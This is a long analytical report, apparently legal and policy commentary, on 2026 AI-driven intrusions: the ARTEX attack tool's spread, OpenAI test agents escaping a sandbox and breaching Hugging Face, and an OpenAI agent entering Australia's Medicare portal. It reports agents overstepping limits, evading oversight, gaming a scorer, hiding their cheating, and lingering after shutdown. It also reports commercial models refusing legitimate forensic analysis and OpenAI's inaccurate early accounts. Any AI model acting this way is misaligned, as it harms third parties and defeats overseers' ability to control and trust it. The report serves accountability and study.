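A case from the Chinese city of Zhuhai is closer to the line between human-directed and autonomous attacks. An agent chose its own targets and attacked indiscriminately, doing what researchers at the security team Unit 42 called "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". But UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that a man in Zhuhai had built and run the system, using a permissive model and publicly available attack code. Telling an agent to attack whatever it can find is still a choice of target, though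 a very broad one. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had asked their models to hack only inside a test. Police should treat the Zhuhai campaign as human-directed, since arresting its operator would make sense.

Google has only weak evidence about who these operators are. It did not name a group or a government, and it based its description of them as Russian-speaking on comments in the code. Hackers copy each other's code, and a comment can be planted to mislead. The evidence about who uses ARTEX is also weak. About 80 percent of the consoles whose language could be identified were in Chinese, but that was the language of the installed version, which may not be the operator's own.

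### What police can do about the people

Two ordinary hacking cases from 2026 show what police can do once they have a suspect. In August, Australian police charged two men in Perth with 14 offences between them over TeamPCP, a group accused of compromising more than 1,000 organisations by tampering with software they relied on. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police had searched properties and seized devices, and that they alleged the group had paid the men in cryptocurrency. One of the charges was for refusing to hand over device passwords. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) describes how private researchers had traced one suspect through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile.

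In October, police in four countries carried out eight searches and made three arrests in an operation against KillSec, a gang that stole data and threatened to publish it. The police located an 18-year-old developer in Athens, according to Skai.gr's *Διεθνές χτύπημα στην ομάδα «KillSec»* (2026).

None of these methods depends on how the suspect did the hacking. An agent may create extra leads, because its operator needs a server to run it on and usually an account with a company that supplies a model. The server company and the model supplier each hold sign-in records and perhaps payment details, and the model supplier may also have the operator's instructions.

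ARTEX users have found a way to stop payment records from leading to them. Amazon investigated Chinese-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal the keys companies use to pay for AI models, then used those keys to run more ARTEX agents to steal more keys. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation", according to Greig. Detectives who trace the payments in such a case will find another victim. The supplier's records may still show which address used the stolen key, but an operator who runs a model on their own machine leaves no such records. The exploit_agent operators ran some of their models this way.

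Seizing a server can stop the agents running on it if the operator has no spare server. Operators start an ARTEX campaign by entering a target, so a seized console might also still hold what they typed. That would be much better evidence of who chose the victim than any pattern in the victim's logs. Investigators have to be quick, though, because half of the consoles researchers found stayed reachable for eight days or less, and a court order to a foreign hosting company can easily take longer.

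By early December 2026, no police force appears to have announced an arrest, indictment, extradition request or server seizure over ARTEX or exploit_agent, though sealed charges may exist. The FBI mentioned its own investigations in the December announcement and described scripts from the attackers' infrastructure, so somebody had seen what was on those machines, but it did not explain how. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary, notes that the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents.

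Private companies have gone further in naming suspects. CrowdStrike, a security firm, linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to Vapor Panda, its name for a group it associates with China. This link may help a detective decide where to look, but it doesn't identify any individual, and a prosecutor would still need to prove what a particular person did.

Extradition may be the hardest step. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, and neither country hands over its own citizens. Prosecutors can still charge a suspect and wait for them to travel. The US has charged a suspected Russian hacker with facilitating a cyber campaign (iTnews, *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign*). An indictment restricts a suspect's life and puts the evidence on record, but the suspect's agents can keep running.

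Victims can help by reporting early. Zurier reports that on 1 December the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted a campaign called Countershift, which aims to get reports of possible intrusions to "those equipped to respond immediately". Because the servers disappear in a week, early reports would probably help ARTEX investigations more than longer prison sentences would.

### How many copies are there?

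Arresting a few operators would leave the tool in circulation. The security company Intezer counted 8,427 ARTEX consoles visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the author had withdrawn the code, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Every copy of ARTEX displays the same small icon in the browser, so Intezer found copies by searching for that icon in records that another company, Validin, had gathered by crawling the internet.

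The total is not a count of attackers, because many of the consoles belong to researchers and lawful testers. It counts a console twice if the console moves to a new address, and it includes every console that appeared over almost six months, although only about 4,200 were online in the final week. But the method misses any console behind a firewall.

Other researchers counted at a single point in time and got smaller numbers. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, found 1,465 machines with exposed consoles in early November, and the FBI cited a figure of over 1,600 a week later. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, looked for 15 tools of this type and found around 4,200 copies on 23 November. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports that ARTEX made up about 70 percent of copies on most days, which implies 2,500 to 3,000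 ARTEX consoles on a typical day. That is roughly consistent with Intezer's weekly figure, since a week-long search also finds consoles that are online for only part of the week.

Shadowserver also runs decoy computers that record attacks. Over two weeks in November, more than 80 of the addresses running these tools sent traffic to the decoys. This is a tiny share of the copies it could see, but the rest may also have been used in attacks, because most targets are not decoys and attackers often route their traffic through other machines. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many ARTEX consoles criminals control.

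Withdrawing the code did not stop the growth in new consoles, which went from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. It is unclear whether the withdrawal contributed to this growth. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day the original disappeared, and news of the attacks was spreading at the same time. Either could explain much of the increase.

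### The author, the code host and the model suppliers

The author could not recall copies that other people had already made. Whether he owed anyone a duty before those copies were made depends on what he intended and knew. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw distributing a program designed primarily for hacking offences if the distributor intends criminals to use it. It exempts authorised testing. China is not a member, but its criminal law similarly prohibits supplying tools made specifically for intrusion, or supplying any tool to someone the supplier knows is using it to break into computer systems.

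ARTEX's author released a testing tool publicly, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove either that he intended crimes or that he knew of a particular criminal when he posted it. His position weakened once reports of abuse came out, because he then knew what some users were doing. He withdrew the code within about three months, but withdrawing it earlier, when researchers were seeing fewer than ten new consoles a week, might have helped.

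The FBI also mentioned a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. A seller has more control than someone who gives code away, and could ask buyers to show that they test systems with permission. The seller's payment records would also be an obvious thing for police to request.

The author, not GitHub, removed the original code. By 24 November, eleven days after the FBI warned about this kind of spread, users had copied the English translation more than 6,900 times within the site. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had published its own warning about ARTEX on 6 November. GitHub's rules permit security code that has both lawful and criminal uses, and allow removal only in rare cases where attackers use the site itself to deliver an attack. ARTEX does not fit that exception, because its users download it and attack from elsewhere.

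There are decent reasons for such a permissive rule, since defenders learn from attack tools and removing one copy from GitHub would not remove it from thousands of private computers. But easy access matters to criminals with little skill, and the FBI warned that ARTEX lets them run complex attacks. GitHub could have taken down the most popular copies while leaving access open to researchers who identified themselves, which would have slowed some novice attackers without doing much harm to defenders. No general law appears to have required this, since the code was not plainly illegal.

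Model suppliers can most directly stop an attack in progress. ARTEX cannot do much without a model, and a supplier that runs the model on its own machines can immediately close an account or cancel a stolen key. It could also require proof that a customer has permission to test a system before its model helps attack that system. A supplier that knowingly kept serving a criminal could be charged with helping to commit the crime, but suppliers generally do not know that a customer is a criminal unless they check. CISA's alert is addressed to possible victims and contains no requests for suppliers.

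Better checks by American companies would probably push more operators towards the Chinese models they already prefer. DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models, so even strict account checks by DeepSeek would not affect operators who run their own copies.

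## The Hugging Face breach

The criminals who used ARTEX wanted to get into other people's computers. When two OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's computers during a test in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and nobody there knew until a week after the intrusion had ended.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text, known as a flag. OpenAI uses it to measure how well new models can hack, and turns off some of the usual safeguards so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on sale to the public. The other, a research model that only a few employees used, did most of the damage.

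The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies. The agents found flaws in Artifactory and used them to get out of the sandbox.

### From the test to the admission

Hugging Face first described the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a longer technical timeline in late July. skybrian quotes the timeline's main figures in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) admitted its models' part in a short statement on 21 July. Its much fuller technical report, published on 26 August, is the main source for what OpenAI did between 17 and 20 July.

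| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July | OpenAI's agents | Got out of the test environment and reached the internet |
| 10 July | OpenAI's agents | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in public data and shared them with each other |
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents | Ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Contained the intrusion; the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC |
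| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received an alert about its own systems and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | Compared evidence and found that they were investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Admitted publicly that the agents were its own |
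| Late July | Hugging Face | Published its technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Published its technical report |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They copied credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its logs, and most of these actions had failed. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The two organisations found that 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through Artifactory and that 700 of these joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

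The two companies' accounts mostly agree, but they start on different days. Hugging Face's record begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI says agents regained internet access on 8 July. Time zones may explain part of the difference, since 02:28 UTC was still the evening of 8 July in San Francisco.

OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face has also changed. In July it said they had gone there to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce a flag for any task. But the agents had read that the scoring program might also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts this and adds that OpenAI's version of the program made no such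 check, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores.

### What Hugging Face could do without knowing whose agent it was

Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the last recorded action was on the Monday. The unsettled period therefore lasted about a week, from roughly 13 July until the two companies compared evidence on 20 July. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

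Hugging Face noticed that the agent software looked like a tool for security research, which was close to the truth. It considered that the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules, or used an open-weight model that had none. Both possibilities assumed a deliberate attack on Hugging Face. The company did not consider that the model might be a developer's own, with its safeguards turned off for a test. On 20 July, the day OpenAI made the connection, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the case as a step from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations.

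Hugging Face responded to the intrusion without knowing its source, and the steps it took would have been right against a gang, a government or a test that had gone astray. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and closed the flaws that had let the intruder in. As a precaution, it also began replacing credentials that the intruder was not known to have taken, and advised its users to do the same.

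Hugging Face couldn't ask anybody to stop the agents, which kept running after they lost access to Hugging Face. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's research systems and eventually gained administrator control of a group of servers there. If they had targeted another company instead, Hugging Face's repairs wouldn't have protected it. Hugging Face also couldn't obtain the agents' transcripts, which would have immediately shown that the agents were taking a test.

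Hugging Face had one possible lead, the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 20 July it told OpenAI that the name had turned up in its investigation. It is unclear whether anybody at Hugging Face had recognised the name before then. If they had, a phone call might have settled the matter several days earlier, though they could reasonably have taken OpenAI for another victim. OpenAI itself was asking whether the intrusion had affected it.

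### The forensic requests that commercial models refused

Hugging Face wanted AI models to read the whole log of the intruder's actions and work out what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The models' safety systems blocked requests because they could not tell a company investigating a break-in from a person planning one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the models "refused a large part of that work".

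Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also meant that the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

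The refusals make it harder for criminals to get help by posing as defenders, as the operators of GTG-1002 did when they told Claude that they were testing defences. Hugging Face said that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. A provider can avoid refusing genuine defenders by checking their identity beforehand. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, to which it added Hugging Face after the breach, but such programmes help only organisations that enrol before they need them. Hugging Face advised others to choose a capable model in advance and have it ready on their own machines, which is sensible for a company with the right hardware but much harder for a small one.

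### How OpenAI traced the agents to itself

Before OpenAI had given its own explanation, Reuters reported in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* that OpenAI staff had spotted clues in the company's logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Reuters could not establish why staff were checking the logs. Its sources also said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's public disclosure. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*.

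According to OpenAI's account, published a month later, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory on 19 July. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and began to stop the tests. They had no reason yet to connect the activity with Hugging Face.

Stolen credentials linked OpenAI's agents to the breach. The agents had been storing files in somebody else's account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them, and its investigators had also found the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that it was responsible.

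By this account, OpenAI searched because the agents had attacked OpenAI, not because of the police report or Hugging Face's disclosure. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, or had attacked only outsiders, there would have been no alert on 19 July and the unsettled period might have lasted much longer. OpenAI was running hacking tests in the same week that Hugging Face announced a break-in by an autonomous agent, yet its account of the next three days mentions only a question about its own data. A developer can find intrusions by searching its test records, as Anthropic later did when it found three.

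OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, gave a more flattering impression by saying that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion into its own systems without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI had to do more than end one test to stop the agents. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down six programs the models had started and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Later that day the company blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. Meanwhile, a different model had found keys the earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Even a victim who reaches the right person at a developer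 may therefore have to wait while the company looks for other copies and anything the agents left behind. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run.

### The police report and the question of malice

The police report has had no visible result. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. By early December 2026 no federal prosecutor appears to have announced charges. Hugging Face has been friendly towards OpenAI in public, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the statement of 21 July.

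Both companies have said nobody meant any harm. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said in August that no human had directed their dangerous actions. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a potentially destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

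There is good evidence that no person chose Hugging Face as a target. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI has published passages in which agents discuss why they are attacking. But OpenAI selected the reviewers, limited their work to the period from 7 to 13 July and supplied the transcripts. As Forlini points out, it has not published the exact prompt that its researchers gave the agents. The prompt very probably doesn't mention Hugging Face, but it is the most direct evidence of what the researchers asked for, and an investigator should want to see it before accepting a finding of autonomy.

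The agents' conduct looks less innocent. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on. A second hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Agents also altered records of their own actions to hide the cheating from the scorer. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". None of this reasoning counts as criminal intent in law, but OpenAI's staff could have read it if anybody had been monitoring the agents.

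### The states take over

State attorneys general responded more visibly than the police. On 3 August, 15 of them, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told him to preserve records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show that it ran them safely. They thought the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

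The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) makes 16 requests under the state's deceptive trade practices law. OpenAI must name everyone involved in the test, describe its safety measures and identify any employee who raised concerns about testing. It must also hand over documents showing what losses anyone suffered, and records of any other intrusions by its models.

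California opened an investigation in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. At the end of September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)).

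Detectives drop a case when there is no culprit to find, but these officials are asking what OpenAI did before the breach, and a finding of autonomy does not answer that question. Their difficulty is that consumer law protects consumers, but the main victim was another technology company, and OpenAI says the breach did not affect its own customers' data. A state relying on consumer law would probably have to show that OpenAI misled the public about its safety precautions, or that the test itself was unfair to the state's residents.

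### Did OpenAI commit a crime?

The main obstacle to prosecution under the CFAA, the US hacking statute, is proving intent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sorts cases by what the user asked for. If a user tells an agent to hack a victim, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the instructions are vague, a court may ask whether the user could foresee the intrusion so clearly that starting the agent amounted to knowing participation. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, intent is much harder to prove.

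The firm wrote this in July, and put the last case on the assumption that there had been no similar incidents before. Ignored warnings or disabled safety controls, it said, could change the analysis. OpenAI's report then disclosed several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided that they did not need to stop it.
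- On 5 July staff found that an intruder had taken over Artifactory with administrator powers. They took it offline and fixed the known flaws, and testing resumed on 7 July.

seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, adds that the paper introducing ExploitGym, which had OpenAI co-authors, had already recorded agents looking beyond the weaknesses they were supposed to attack. An earlier model captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had found the other 90 through some other flaw. This is weaker evidence than the events at OpenAI. An agent that finds the wrong flaw in a test program has cheated, but it has not left the test.

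A prosecutor would cite these warnings along with the decision to reduce the safeguards. OpenAI saw its agents reach the internet without permission and then ran more hacking tests. If staff avoided finding out where the agents were going, the prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, the rule that a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact may count as knowing it.

A recent ruling may help settle who accessed the computers in this case. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI browser assistant shopped on Amazon for its users after Amazon had told the company to stay away. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. The court held that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon's site, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth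 Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)).

The law firm Cooley thinks the ruling may give AI developers some protection. It probably gives OpenAI very little here, because OpenAI was the user as well as the developer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that with Perplexity's assistant, the connection to Amazon always came from the customer's own browser. No customer was involved in OpenAI's case. However, Perplexity's users had asked for something on Amazon's site, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents for anything from Hugging Face. The ruling concerned an injunction early in a civil case, so courts may well refine it.

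OpenAI's defence is that no employee intended or knew of any access to Hugging Face. Most of what staff saw in May and June happened on OpenAI's own network, where the company can authorise any activity. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech* (2011) that carelessness is not wilful blindness, which requires believing that a fact is probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Staff were not trying to stay ignorant, since they took the compromised server offline on 5 July and reported the flaw to its maker the next day.

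The knowledge was also spread across teams. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, but courts have been more reluctant to establish intent this way. On the public facts, the defence looks considerably stronger. That would change if the states' subpoenas showed that an employee knew agents were inside other companies' systems and left them running.

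Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. Such an offence would fit the breach better than a law written for people who break in, but legislators would have to decide whether an internal test counts as a release.

### Who pays for the damage?

To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result. In California, OpenAI could not escape liability just by saying that the AI had acted on its own. According to Alston & Bird, a recent state law generally rules out this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. The victim must still prove its case. Other laws determine whether OpenAI had to report the breach to regulators.

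Much of the evidence of carelessness comes from OpenAI. It already used software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble to monitor most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it did not use that software on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but the summary OpenAI published the same day says they "should have", which a claimant's lawyer would certainly quote.

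The victim might not need to explain how the models work. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares such cases to one in which a self-driving car runs a red light and a court can infer fault from the event itself (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). An agent leaving a sealed test and taking over a stranger's servers seems to suggest fault at least as strongly.

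OpenAI could reply that it had built a sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The monitoring estimate comes from a system that OpenAI improved by studying this incident, so it does not prove that the July version would have raised the alarm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence is harder to establish while the norms for AI safety are still emerging. OpenAI might also be able to reduce the damages by blaming Hugging Face for the flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

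Hugging Face's losses could also be a problem, because many American courts do not award damages in negligence for purely financial harm, and much of the cost here was the time of staff and consultants. Hugging Face would argue that the agents had damaged its property by taking over servers that it then had to rebuild. Even so, the case that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care looks strong. The late May warning is especially hard to explain away, since OpenAI's own staff had seen agents reach the internet, and agents that have done so once may do it again.

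Strict liability would make OpenAI pay however careful it had been. Courts traditionally reserve it for unusual activities, such as blasting with explosives, that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care. The best argument for applying it here is that after OpenAI fixed the known flaws in early July and restarted its tests, the agents found another way out within about a day. Few companies run tests like this, and OpenAI can price the risk better than a stranger whose servers an agent might target. A company that must pay for every escape has a reason to spend more on containment, or to delay a test until it can run it safely.

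Calo thinks courts are unlikely to go this far under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. The test's purpose also counts in OpenAI's favour, because developers run ExploitGym to discover dangerous abilities before they release a model, and a company that feared unlimited liability might test less. A victim would also have trouble making both arguments together, since stronger evidence that ordinary monitoring would have prevented the breach makes it harder to show that no amount of care can make the test safe.

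Strict liability for defective products is no easier to apply. The research model that did most of the damage was never for sale, and Hugging Face was not using it. Product law better fits a case where someone buys an agent and it then attacks a third party.

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued, and seems unlikely to, because it has good relations with OpenAI. The agents also used other people's accounts, including that of a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used that customer's application as a base for the attack. These people could also bring claims, but their losses may be too small to justify the expense. California's lawsuit may therefore be the first case in which a court can decide how careful a developer must be when it tests a model that can hack.

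## The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its old training and test records for other organisations that its agents had broken into. By 12 August 2026 it had found that an agent had entered an Australian government website in June. Nobody in Australia knew about the intrusion, and OpenAI took four weeks to report it by email. Hugging Face, by contrast, had known about its own intrusion and investigated it for a week without knowing whose agent was responsible.

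The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which lets anyone look up totals, such as spending on a type of medicine in a given area. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia.

### From the break-in to the announcement

Much of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on them for its timeline.

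OpenAI had given an experimental model an ordinary research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that the model was for internal use and did not have all the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another federal body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It turned to the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 am Australian Eastern time on 19 June. There it found that the server would run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

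OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia's public address for reporting security problems at 2.42 am on 10 September. Cybersecurity staff found the email at 2.12 pm the next day, almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. On Monday 14 September they began testing whether the flaw was real, and repair work began at the same time. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September with help from penetration testers.

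The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the federal response to major cyber incidents, learned of the breach nine days after the email. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the UN General Assembly.

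That was 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not find the intrusion in its own records for about 54 of those days. For the next 29, OpenAI knew about it but Australia did not. The government's slow handling of the email falls within the last 14 days, so even a perfect response would have shortened the delay by at most 14 days.

### What the agents reached

The search of OpenAI's records also found activity at other Australian agencies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the date OpenAI told each agency.

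| Agency | What OpenAI says its models did | When OpenAI told the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting settings and survey totals | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used credentials that a public crime map supplies to browsers, and received settings, logs and website metadata | 18 September |
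| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Failed to get past access controls; downloaded statistics that appear to have been public | 24 September |

By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI and the government agree that there is no evidence the agents obtained anybody's medical records. They seemed at first to disagree about whether the agent had written files to an internal server, as Albanese said it had. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, and treated Albanese's claim as uncorroborated. But OpenAI had already told Services Australia privately,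 in the email of 10 September, that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI's public statement in late September confirmed that the model had written files.

The change in OpenAI's account of credentials is more serious. Its email reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that believes an intruder took no passwords or keys has less reason to replace them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. It waited four weeks, and its account of the credentials was still wrong. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information.

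### A vulnerability, a hack or a misaligned model

OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", and it went to an inbox for people who find flaws. Those people usually write to warn that somebody could break in, but OpenAI was writing because its model already had. Although the email included the details, the agency's staff treated it like any other tip-off and checked whether the flaw existed. This is a sensible first step for a public inbox, which probably receives many mistaken reports. When the sender admits to an intrusion, though, the agency needs to save its logs and look for damage whether or not the flaw is still there.

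The delay did little harm. The agent had finished its task in June, so nobody needed to stop it. The main risk was that somebody else would find the same flaw, which the testers confirmed was still there in mid-September. An earlier alert to the Coordinator might also have helped other agencies, because the Coordinator has a national view and could have asked OpenAI on the first day which other Australian systems its models had touched. The Institute of Health and Welfare, which the agent had tried before it turned to Medicare, heard from OpenAI two weeks after Services Australia did.

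Albanese called the event a "hack". Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese described it in a speech to the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Security staff had been handling the matter as a repair job, but it now occupied ministers, a government taskforce and a parliamentary committee. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported a few days later that departments also had to review the security of their outdated computer systems.

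"Hack" is a fair word for what the agent did, because running commands on a stranger's server without permission is hacking by any ordinary standard. But the word also wrongly suggests a human hacker. On the day of Albanese's announcement, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which advises the prime minister, attributed the incident to "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task" in its *Terms of Reference* for a review of the case. The phrase means that the model did something its developer had not intended, which amounts to a finding of autonomy, although PM&C did not call it that.

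The government reached this finding within two weeks of the email, but it relied largely on OpenAI's account. Only OpenAI had the agent's instructions and the record of its reasoning. The company offered Services Australia supporting evidence, and its account is easy to believe because nobody at the company had an obvious reason to send a model to steal statistics about skin medicines. As with the Hugging Face test, an investigator should still ask to see the original instructions, because a company whose employee had misused an agent would have a strong motive to attribute the intrusion to a misaligned model.

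### The police and Washington

The government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law when Kwon gave evidence on 6 October. Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. As of early December, the Australian Federal Police do not appear to have announced an investigation, and nobody has announced charges. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked on 10 November whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

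The government's review recommended that the Attorney-General's Department consult the police about changing the criminal law.

There is also no public sign that the Australian government complained to the United States. It had little basis for a complaint, since a claim that the United States had failed in due diligence would require American officials to have known what the agent was doing. Albanese raised the matter with Altman, who was in New York the same week to brief the UN Security Council. Altman was the right person to approach because only OpenAI could search its records for other Australian victims or change how it trained its models. But Albanese's disappointment had no legal force, and OpenAI chose the remedies itself. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and promised credits to help defend Australian systems and a taskforce of outside Australian experts.

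### What the Rapid Review found

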